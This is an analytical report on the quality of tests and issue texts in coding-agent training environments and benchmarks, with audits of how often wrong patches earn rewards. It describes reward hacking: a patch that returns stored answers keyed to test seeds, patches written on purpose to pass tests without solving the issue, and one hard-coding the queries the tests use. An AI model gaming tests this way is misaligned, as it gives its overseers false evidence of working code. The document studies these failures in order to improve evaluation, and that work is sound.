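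Separate authors help only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a request has one correct and one wrong reading, and a writer chooses the wrong one 10% of the time. If the solution and the tests are based on a single reading, about 10% of the accepted tasks are wrong. If two writers choose independently, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18%, and the check rejects those tasks, so about 1.2% of the accepted tasks (1 out of 82) are wrong. With two copies of the same model, or two models trained on similar text, the error rate will probably fall between 1.2% and 10%, because a phrase that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

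Zhu and colleagues argue that test writing and implementation verify each other, since a fault in either makes the tests fail. That is true of faults that the two agents don't share, but the solver in SWE-Playground can read the tests and adopt their faults. If it correctly makes four calls and a test wrongly expects three, the easiest way to pass is to change its code. The passing attempt then counts as confirmation of the faulty test. Training on that attempt could also teach a model to abandon a correct reading of a request whenever a test conflicts with it.

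R2E-Gym's model may write a poor test, but the risk is lower because the test has to accept a repair written by the developers. The Click task is also partly protected, because existing code already handled "straße" correctly. By contrast, `code_instruct` uses the repository's code only as inspiration, and in SWE-Playground a model writes even the code surrounding a task.

### What a perfect score for reference solutions means

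The release notes of *Repo2RLEnv* report a mean reward of 1.000 for `code_instruct` on Click. The score comes from an ordinary test run that uses the stored solution instead of an agent's patch. It means that the container started, the solution went into the right files, the tests finished and the grader read their result correctly. This is useful to know because a fault in any of these steps would give a good agent no reward.

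The retry task would also score 1.000. So would a task whose only test was `assert True`, because the score by itself doesn't show that the tests fail when the solution is missing. The release notes also don't give the number of tasks, so the average may cover only a few. They report the same 1.000 for the options that inject bugs, compare functions, mine security repairs and mine renamed code, although these get their tests in very different ways. Because the score is the same for all of them, it is of little use for judging the quality of any one method's tests.

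Detecting a shared misunderstanding requires comparing the request with the tests. The page for version 0.8.2 of *Repo2RLEnv* describes a quality gate for every option that checks whether results are repeatable and whether the tests agree with the solution, uses a language model as judge, and filters out tests that reject correct solutions. Further down, however, it lists the model-judged gate as planned for version 0.9. The page for version 0.4.0 contains the same contradiction, with the gate planned for version 0.4. In the credits of the first release, the developers wrote that they re-implement the four-stage quality check of another project, SWE-Bench++. In later versions they changed this to "we'll re-implement".

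Most likely, the description was always a plan and no model judged the tasks in version 0.8.2. The package had a fast check of each dataset's structure, before-and-after test runs for mined pull requests, a requirement that injected bugs break a test, and the trial runs with stored solutions. None of these would have caught the error in the retry task. A model judge might have caught it if it read "retries" correctly, but it could also have made the same mistake as the writer.

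### Why developers generate tasks this way

Most methods that start by breaking working code produce repair tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that software engineers do much more than repair bugs, and their system can turn a single project into tasks that involve building features, writing tests, repairing bugs and recreating a library. Zhao and colleagues include 60 requests for new or extended features. Mined pull requests also contain work other than repairs, but the mix depends on what developers happened to do and whether they left tests.

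Generation also gives the task maker some control over difficulty. A prompt can specify a larger project, forbid a convenient library or require a particular algorithm. The task maker has less control over why a task is difficult. SWE-Playground's solvers needed to see the tests because the tests required exact conformity, which is a different kind of difficulty from that of a hard algorithm.

SWE-Playground can create tasks without a pull request, an issue or even a repository, and it can move to a new area with little more than a new prompt. Newly written tasks also have no published solution that a model could have memorized, which is Zhao and colleagues' main reason for not reusing old pull requests. Mined tasks also have faults, so it would be unfair to compare generated tests with a perfect set of human ones.

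Some evidence suggests that generated text does little harm to training. A model that Jain and colleagues trained on 400 trajectories from real GitHub issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 trajectories from generated issues solved 27.8%. But the generated issues came from real commits, so this result is weak evidence about invented projects. Zhu and colleagues' model improved on SWE-bench Verified after training on invented projects. In both experiments, however, the models learned by imitating a competent agent, and faulty tests probably do the least damage in that kind of training. Zhu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on their tests to future work.

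## Tests that accept wrong solutions

An agent's true success rate, p, is the share of its patches that are correct, whether or not they pass the tests. The tests will misclassify some patches. The false-accept rate, a, is the share of wrong patches that pass, and the false-reject rate, b, is the share of correct patches that fail.

A training program sees only which patches passed. Of all attempts, a fraction p(1 − b) is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)a is wrong and passes. The share of rewarded patches that are correct is therefore

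p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

If an agent correctly solves 30% of its tasks, 1,000 attempts produce 300 correct patches and 700 wrong ones. Tests that pass 10% of wrong patches and fail 5% of correct ones would then reward 285 correct patches and 70 wrong ones, so 80% of the rewards go to correct patches. If the agent solves only 5% of its tasks, the same tests reward about 48 correct patches and 95 wrong ones, and the correct share drops to 33%. Wrong patches therefore receive a larger share of the rewards on harder tasks, because the agent submits more of them.

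False rejects have less effect on this share. In the first example, raising the false-reject rate b from 5% to 30% would lower the share only from 80% to 75%. The main problem with false rejects is that correct attempts go unrewarded.

The false-accept rate also depends on the agent, because it is the share of that agent's wrong patches that pass the tests. If a wrong shortcut passes, reinforcement learning makes it more common, and the rate rises even though the tests haven't changed.

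### Wrong fixes in published training data

One way to look for false accepts is to check how many rewarded patches are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with the 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories that Yang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Its third version, from November 2026, has the fullest results.

Rajan excluded the patches that matched the gold patch and took one of the others for each task in 12 repositories. A language model read the issue text, the gold patch and the agent's patch, and wrote a script that called the changed code on several new inputs. The model also marked which inputs the issue text described. Rajan ran the script twice with the gold patch, to discard inputs whose results vary from run to run, and once with the agent's patch. This gave a usable comparison for 873 patches.

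Of these 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input. This is a poor measure of correctness, since two good fixes can differ on an input that nobody specified. A smaller group of 169 patches (19.4%) differed on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong (6.9% of all patches), 91 to be harmless and 18 to be unclear. Many of the harmless patches differed only in ordering, formatting or random draws.

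A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if we count only those both models called wrong, and 10.5% if we count those either model called wrong. Every reviewer was a Claude model and no person labeled any case, so the reviews may share blind spots. The 12 repositories were also not a random sample. A later pass over the remaining trajectories brought the total to 324 wrong fixes.

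One of the wrong fixes recognizes the random seeds that the test uses and returns answers from a stored table. This looks like deliberate cheating, which is easier in SWE-smith because the agent can read the failing tests. Another fix loads only 400 of the 589 lexers it should load, which are components that each break down the source code of one language. That could be an ordinary incomplete repair. Both fixes counted as successes and went into the training data.

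These results allow a rough estimate of a. Yang and colleagues' teacher passed the tests in 36% of its attempts. If about 7% of those passes were wrong and the tests rejected no correct patches, then about 66% of all attempts were wrong, including the 2.5% that were rewarded, which puts a at roughly 4%. For a weaker model that truly solves 5% of the tasks, the same rate would make about two in five rewarded patches wrong. The real share could be lower, because a weak model's mistakes may be cruder and easier to catch, or higher, if the model learned which shortcuts pass.

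Rajan repeated the audit on trajectories from R2E-Gym, which combines real commits with partly generated tests and issue texts. In the first review, 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) were judged wrong. One sent a web cookie to every subdomain even when the user had chosen the setting that should prevent this.

The third dataset was NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, whose tasks come from real pull requests. Rajan found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts, or 2.3%. Including eight more cases that only one of two models classified as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%. For two of the nine wrong fixes, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that did not address the issue could pass.

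### What a deliberate attacker can get past the tests

Past attempts don't show how often an agent could pass the tests with a wrong solution if it tried to. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue text, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which Rajan told it not to reproduce.

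Version 1 of the paper reported success on 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%). Rajan compared the passing patches with the gold patches and found that the model had produced the real repair on three of the 14 tasks. Two of these repairs were line-for-line copies, and the third differed only in using `return None` instead of `return`. The tests correctly accepted these three patches, so the number of successes fell to 11 (22.4%).

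Even the 22.4% rate uses a loose definition of "hackable", which counts a task if a passing patch differs from the gold patch on any input that Rajan tried. Only four tasks (8.2%) had a passing patch that differed on a case from the issue. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs, or 21.8% if only differences on cases from the issue count.

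When Rajan withheld the gold patch from Sonnet 5.5, the model's success rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the gold patch. The model may have memorized some of these repairs. But when a repair is small, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, which limits how often an agent will produce a wrong patch that passes.

Rajan also checked whether loose tests inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, agents solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack about 29 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that gap probably exists because the tests for these tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled three runs of the attack, a modest effect remained.

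### An audit of 21,099 training tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, searched on a much larger scale for wrong patches that pass the tests. They started with 21,099 tasks from three public training sets: 3,606 from R2E-Gym, 6,584 mined tasks from SWE-rebench V2, and 10,909 from Scale-SWE, which is built from pull requests but has issue texts written by an agent.

The first stage uses no language model. It repeats the acceptance check and records which individual assertions go from failing to passing. It removed 3,238 tasks. In 1,652 of them, the gold patch did not make the required tests pass, even though this check is standard for these datasets. The others had no container, could not be measured reliably or failed for other reasons.

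In the second stage, an agent running the language model Qwen3.8-27B examined the remaining 17,861 tasks. It had a terminal, the issue text, the gold patch, the tests and the records from the first stage. It checked, in order, whether the gold patch solved the issue, whether the tests graded the work requested in the issue, and whether the issue stated what was needed to pass the tests. It rejected a task at the first serious fault.

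The middle question is hard to answer by reading, so the agent wrote new patches and ran them through the same grading program that computes rewards in training. Some were plausible but wrong patches that a competent developer might write from the issue text alone, such as a repair that covers only the reported example. Others were correct but different from the gold patch. Liu and colleagues labeled the tests too loose if a wrong patch earned the full reward, and too restrictive if a correct one earned nothing. They found tests that were too restrictive in 3,143 tasks.

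The tests were too loose in 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, or 30.0%. Another 307 tasks also had loose tests, but Liu and colleagues counted these under faulty gold patches because the agent checks the gold patch first. Only 7,500 tasks passed the whole audit, and 1,233 of those needed their issue text rewritten.

The clearest example is a task from Pillow, the Python image library, that had passed the standard check. A user reported that inverting a black-and-white image caused a crash, and expected every pixel to be flipped. The only test that decides the reward calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward. Another task, which had also passed the standard check, was based on a request to rename a class. A patch that left the class unchanged and only added a second name for it passed all 20 tests.

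The grading program awarded these rewards, but the language model classified the patches as wrong, and it can be mistaken. When Liu and colleagues later used the same model to tighten the 5,351 sets of tests, it reclassified 281 of them as not weak. The agent probably also missed some weak sets, because failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove that none exists.

### Why 30% of tasks and 7% of patches do not conflict

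The 30% is the share of tasks on which an agent looking for a wrong patch found one that passed the tests. The 7% is the share of rewarded patches that were wrong when an agent was trying to solve the task. The two figures can differ because an agent can solve a task correctly even if its tests would have accepted a wrong patch.

Both audits cover R2E-Gym, which allows a more direct comparison. Liu and colleagues found loose tests in 986 of its 3,515 validated tasks (28%), and Rajan judged 5.4% of its rewarded patches to be wrong. If both figures hold for the whole dataset and rewarded patches are spread evenly over the tasks, about one in five rewarded patches on the loose tasks is wrong.

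That ratio describes a teacher model's recorded attempts. An agent trained with reinforcement learning could learn to take the shortcut on every task that permits one, which could raise the share of wrong patches from 5% toward 28%. Hard tasks carry a particular risk. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences in reward among them. The model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail, but if one wrong patch happens to pass, the algorithm reinforces it.

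### How well human-written tests do

Loose tests are also common in benchmarks that rely on human-written tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

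They then had a language model write tests to expose differences from the gold patch, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. The 51 undecided cases show how often an issue's text leaves the correct behavior unclear, even to someone who has the gold patch and a failing test.

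*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that strengthens existing tests. It first writes tests for code near the repair that the existing tests don't reach. It then writes plausible but wrong variants of the gold patch and adds a test to catch each variant that still passes. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, about one in five, from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

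In one Django task, the developers had changed how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords stored as text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The stronger tests use a password stored as a number, so those patches fail. Numeric passwords are rare, and some reviewers might have accepted the patches anyway.

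Tests derived from a gold patch can also reject good solutions. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their new tests required details of the gold patch. They then corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15%. Of 100 rejected patches they examined by hand, nearly half had faulty logic, and about a third fixed the main case but missed others.

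Conference slides by Yu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks don't have more thorough tests. The new tests caught at least one previously passing patch on 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (65%), compared with 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although SWE-bench Pro was much harder for agents. In the formula, this is the problematic combination of a lower true success rate and a false-accept rate that doesn't fall with it.

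In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined each attempt individually. One agent split the request into separate requirements, looked for any that the attempted patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the gold patch passed it and the attempted patch failed it. A second agent then judged whether the request required what the test checked, without using the gold patch to infer requirements. Yao and colleagues also excluded violations of requirements that the request only implied and most of the models had skipped.

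This method refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, or 34.4%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch. DeepSWE supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted attempts, so the overall rate mainly describes that benchmark. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand and meant to accept any correct solution. The highest rate, 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, comes from 28 attempts at only two tasks.

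Careful maintenance doesn't remove the problem either. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring SWE-bench Pro tasks to produce SWE-bench Pro V2. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the V2 tasks, once without the tests and once with them, and confirmed a wrong patch that passed on 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained only a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. The same kind of attack worked on 9 of 112 tasks in a later version of DeepSWE and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Some human-written tests are evidently much harder to cheat than others.

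### Are generated tasks worse?

These audits looked at different agents and used different definitions of a wrong patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 39 sources on the subject and declined to combine their error rates for this reason. Side by side, the rates show how much depends on the auditor:

| Tasks | Who wrote the tests | Audit | Passing patches | Judged wrong |
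|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Developers | Rajan | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Developers or a model | Rajan | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | Developers | Rajan | 384 | 2.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers | Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers | Wang and colleagues | 877 | about 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers | Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% |
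| SWE-bench Pro | Developers | Yao and colleagues | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | Benchmark authors | Yao and colleagues | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Benchmark authors | Rajan | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The two rows for DeepSWE differ by a factor of almost 50. The audits used different benchmark versions and agents, but most of the gap probably comes from how the auditors judged the patches. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) behaved differently from the gold patch on a requirement stated in the request, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two models then both classified 47 of the patches as wrong, and a strict final review confirmed only 12. The auditors may have found differences at similar rates but disagreed about which ones mattered.

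Audits can also differ on individual patches. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, it rejected 248 patches, only half of which their own audit had refuted.

The table does not show that generated tasks generally reward more wrong solutions than mined ones. SWE-smith's rate is about the same as the lowest of the three rates for SWE-bench Verified, which contains human-screened tasks. SWE-smith keeps only bugs that the developers' tests detect, so its tests may match the bug better than tests that developers wrote quickly for a new repair.

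Rajan's later pass over the remaining SWE-smith trajectories, about 4,100, found 264 wrong fixes, or roughly 6%. Rajan used the same procedure on Open-SWE-Traces and found 2.3%. The mined tasks therefore had the lower rate, but different agents had produced the two sets of trajectories. SWE-smith's visible tests may also have contributed to the gap, and its makers could hide them without giving up generated bugs.

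The evidence against tests written by language models is stronger. Liu and colleagues audited validated tasks and found tests that were too loose in 22% of those from SWE-rebench V2, where developers wrote the tests, 28% of those from R2E-Gym, where a model wrote some of them, and 36% of those from Scale-SWE. They say in one passage that humans wrote Scale-SWE's tests and in another, more detailed passage that an agent did. If the more detailed passage is right, loose tests were more common in the datasets with more generated tests, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

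Wu and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which a model wrote tests for 449 tasks. Two other models' patches were checked first against those tests and then against a benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 from one model (22%) and 58 of 176 from the other (33%) failed the hidden tests. Some of these may have been correct patches that the hidden tests wrongly rejected. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25% and 36%.

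None of these audits covers projects written entirely by models, such as those in SWE-Playground, so the false-accept rate for such tasks is unknown.

### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

A patch can satisfy the issue even though no project would accept it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches covered 95 tasks, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

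The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejected patches count as false accepts under the formula. The maintainers rejected some for failing to solve the issue or for breaking other code. They rejected others for poor quality, such as verbose code or ignored project conventions, though these patches may do exactly what the issue asks. An agent loses no reward in training for either kind of patch if the reward comes only from the tests.

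The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents, unlike most human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models may well do better, especially on style, which improved from one Claude model to the next.

Agents' contributions to live projects fail for some of the same reasons. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 fixes submitted by five coding agents. Maintainers merged many of them, but a substantial fraction stayed open or were closed unmerged. Frequent causes were failing tests, incomplete fixes, and timing and workflow issues that had little to do with the code.

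Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined repairs that agents wrote to make programs faster. Of 30 merged repairs, nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Most of the tests merged with these repairs also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show whether the repairs worked.

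## Tests and issue texts that ask for different things

A test can also reject a patch that does everything the issue asked for. One Django issue asks for `length_is`, a filter for web page templates, to be deprecated in favor of another filter, `length`. Deprecating a filter normally means that it keeps working but warns anyone who uses it. The test checks the exact wording of the warning, which the issue doesn't give, so an agent that writes a sensible warning in its own words gets no reward.

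The case comes from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of task quality. Human reviewers had marked the test as inadequate. A language model rated it adequate, and matched the reviewers' rating only when the paper's system gave the model a guideline drawn from earlier human reviews.

Strict tests raise the false-reject rate, b in the formula. For the Django task, b is probably close to 100%, because few agents will write the developers' sentence by chance. An agent might remember the sentence from Django's published code, in which case the task would reward memory. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, about 18% of the tasks had overly strict tests.

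### Wording, names and incidental behavior

Developers write tests like this one for their own solution, where an exact comparison is useful because it catches accidental changes. The test becomes a problem when task makers use it to grade solutions that the developers never saw.

Function names cause a similar problem. A test for a bug fix usually calls existing functions, but a test for a new feature may call functions that the agent has yet to write, and the agent has to guess their names if the issue doesn't give them.

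Other tests depend on how a solution is implemented. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two correct repairs to Redis, a database. A script was passing large numbers to Redis in scientific notation, but one command expects plain digits. One repair changes how the script code formats numbers, and the other changes a condition in a separate number-conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both repairs, but a test that checks for a call to a particular helper function could reject one of them.

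### Tests that record what the code does

Every test needs an expected result. Developers can work it out from what they want the program to do, but a test writer that has only the code can do little more than run the code and record its output.

R2E does this by design, because it takes its expected outputs from the original function. Suppose the original `chunk` had always dropped an incomplete last piece. An R2E-style test with five items would then require output without the fifth, and an agent that kept it would fail. Checking the original function against its own outputs would not reveal the mistake.

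*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting function to show two ways a test can go wrong. The function must return a sorted list and leave the original list unchanged. If the existing code rearranges the original list, a test copied from that code may require the rearrangement, which the specification forbids. A test may also require one order for two items with the same sort key, although the specification allows either. A written description doesn't help if a model produced it from the faulty code. This applies to R2E's expanded docstrings, which a model bases partly on recorded inputs and outputs.

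Several studies have examined whether model-written tests capture what a program does or what its developers intended. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied four small or early language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They gave the models correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects and asked them to judge or write test oracles, the parts of tests that state the expected result. The models mostly followed the code's actual behavior, including its faults. They did up to 15.4% better when tests and variables had developers' names rather than automatically generated ones, probably because good names hint at the code's purpose.

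In a newer study, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

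Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In a SciPy example, the fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and Haiku wrote a test that required the error.

The procedure made this outcome more likely, because Haiku could revise each test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code. The rates therefore reflect this common way of generating tests more than the model's own judgment. Test writers that never see the code may do better. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from a written requirement alone, and these results agreed more with the requirement than with the program. However, the experiment covered only ten bugs, and the researchers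 wrote the requirements after comparing the faulty and repaired code.

In a training task, the tests must pass with the gold patch, so they can't require the bug that the agent has to repair. The only mistakes they can require are those in the reference code. Such mistakes should be fairly rare in an established library and more common in `code_instruct`, where a model writes the reference solution.

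SWE-smith is less exposed to this problem because it uses the projects' existing tests, but models may be writing a growing share of those. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, and at the end 83% to 91% of the tests still passed when the fault was present.

### How well model-written tests judge other patches

Lu and colleagues went beyond the two-run check by running model-written tests on many other patches. They drew tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. They removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or tied to one solution, and tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce, which left 619. For each task they collected patches by many coding agents, on average 45 that passed the official tests and 89 that failed.

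Twelve combinations of a model and agent software then wrote a set of tests for each task. The best of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and its tests got everything right on 57 tasks, or 9.21%. On those tasks, the tests passed the two-run check, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. These are the results for five of the twelve, as shares of the 619 tasks:

| Model | Passed the two-run check | Accepted every correct patch | Rejected every wrong patch | All three |
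|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 28.6% | 47.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 22.9% | 49.4% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 37.6% | 3.7% |

The last column sets a demanding standard because a typical task requires about 133 correct verdicts. If each verdict were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all the verdicts would be correct on only 26% of such tasks. The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

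The first two columns are more informative about training tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests passed the two-run check on 59.3% of the tasks but accepted every correct patch on only 28.6%. So on more than half of the tasks where its tests passed the check, they must have rejected at least one correct patch. The same is true of both Claude models in the table. A task maker who relied on the two-run check would have kept all of these tests.

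Lu and colleagues distinguish two main faults. Tests have "solution bias" when they reject correct patches because of how the patches work, and "weak specification" when they don't check enough of the required behavior. One set of tests can have both. In a task from the Caddy web server, the server failed to start if the `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol's tests didn't check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. They also rejected a correct patch because they required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require.

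The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses either, so the official test may be the one that is too strict. Lu and colleagues label patches by their results on the official tests, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in those labels. This matters most for DeepSWE, where GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted only 34% of the patches labeled correct. Audits by Yao and colleagues and by Rajan gave very different estimates of how many passing patches on that benchmark are wrong.

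Learning to write tests may also help agents repair code. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on repair trajectories, and it solved 67.5% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding test-writing trajectories selected by the two-run check raised the score to 69.5%, and adding ones selected by how well their tests classified other patches raised it to 70.2%. The gain from better selection is small, and some of the overall gain may come from having about twice as much training data.

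### Tests that fail to reproduce the bug

Many model-written tests don't get as far as judging other patches. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, examined 994 tests written to reproduce bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The tests came from two tools, AssertFlip and OpenHands, each running two small OpenAI models. Of these tests, 435 failed the two-run check, and the team sorted the failures by hand:

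- Mechanical failures accounted for 258. In 120 of these the test environment broke, and in 101 the test used a library incorrectly.
- Another 158 tests ran but checked the wrong thing, set up the wrong input or never triggered the bug.
- Only 19 came from misunderstanding the issue. One, for example, ignored a requirement to use Django's system for changing database tables.

Such failures waste a task maker's time but don't get into the dataset. With OpenHands, the share of failing tests fell from 91.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 39.2% for the newer GPT-5-mini. The share of tests that reflected a misunderstanding of the issue did not fall (4 of 196 for GPT-4o-mini and 11 of 464 for GPT-5-mini), but these counts are too small to show a trend.

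Filippelli and colleagues then added a sentence of guidance to 11 issues whose tests had failed, and seven of the new tests worked. The guidance fixed all three tests with a wrong assertion, but only two of the six that had misused a library. The team wrote the guidance after seeing the failures, so the experiment shows that a more complete issue text can help, but not how to write one in advance.

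### How models write issue texts

In SWE-smith, a model writes each issue text from the code change, a failing test and the test's output. These inputs show where the bug is and which input to the code will decide the reward. The prompt tells the model not to reveal the cause of the bug or name the test, but Yang and colleagues don't check whether the finished text is vague or gives away the solution.

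Even an issue text that follows the prompt can reveal part of the test, because the model bases its example on the test. The sample report for `chunk` used the same four numbers as the test, so a patch that handled only those numbers would satisfy both the report and the test.

Other task makers give similar instructions or add checks. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), an agent writes the issue as a user would and describes only the visible failure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a repository and writes a request to restore it. The model's developers inspect each request for implementation details and search the environment for surviving copies of the deleted code. They also try to make the tests accept other implementations.

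### Does training need real issues?

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of issue text on 600 undone pull requests: the original issues, issues written by a model, the code and output of one failing test, and fixed templates. Some of the templates named the faulty file or function, while one gave no details.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks as teacher. Yang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 259 successful trajectories from each group and measured it on SWE-bench Verified:

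| Issue text | Teacher's successful trajectories | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |
| Written by a model | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Failing test and its output | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that model-written issues are comparable to real ones. The gap of 0.1 points is half a task out of 500, but the experiment could easily have missed a larger difference. If the margins are standard errors, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4.5 points in favor of the model-written issues to 4.7 points in favor of the real ones. Even if the margins are 95% intervals, the real issues could be better by 2.4 points, almost a third of the student's score. The scores also don't show that fixed templates are worse.

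The design also hides some possible differences. The student learned only from attempts that passed, so issues too vague to solve had no effect on its training. The team also used the same number of trajectories from each group, which removed the advantage of issue texts that let the teacher solve more tasks. All the bugs came from real pull requests, so the result may not hold for invented bugs. The R2E-Gym comparison of real and generated issues has most of the same limits.

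The students' behavior gives clearer evidence than their scores, which are nearly the same. On the 500 benchmark tasks, the student trained with model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs, compared with 127 for the student trained with failing tests, a difference far too large to be chance. The second student's teacher had received a ready-made test and had little reason to write a script to reproduce the bug, and the student learned not to write one either.

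### Issue texts that reveal too much or too little

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of human-written issues with opposite faults. In one, the issue requires the program to check a commit's full identifier, but the test uses only the first seven characters. Fu and colleagues call this task unsolvable, presumably because a patch that follows the issue fails the test. In the other, the issue names the file and the exact string to change, so the agent has almost nothing to work out.

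If the issue omits something the tests require, correct attempts fail. Reinforcement learning then gets little training signal from the task, and an attempt that passes may be rewarded for a lucky guess, remembered code or a look at visible tests. In fine-tuning, the main problem is the teacher's wasted work, though an occasional lucky guess can still enter the training data.

If the issue text reveals the solution, nearly every attempt passes, and reinforcement learning again gets little signal. This fault probably harms fine-tuning more, because a passing trajectory enters the training data even if the agent investigated nothing. The student model that stopped reproducing bugs had been trained on such trajectories.

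Fu and colleagues therefore filtered their 45,320 tasks by difficulty, keeping about 9,000 after removing those that agents could not solve or solved too easily. This filter catches the extreme cases but misses tasks whose issue text gives away only half of a difficult repair.

Adding missing details to an issue can reveal part of the solution. Adding the exact warning to the Django issue, for example, would make the task solvable but would also give the agent a line of the solution. It would be better for the test to check only the type of warning. Rewriting the issue makes more sense when the agent needs a fact it can't work out, such as the name of a new function. Liu and colleagues rewrote 1,233 issue texts in their audit.

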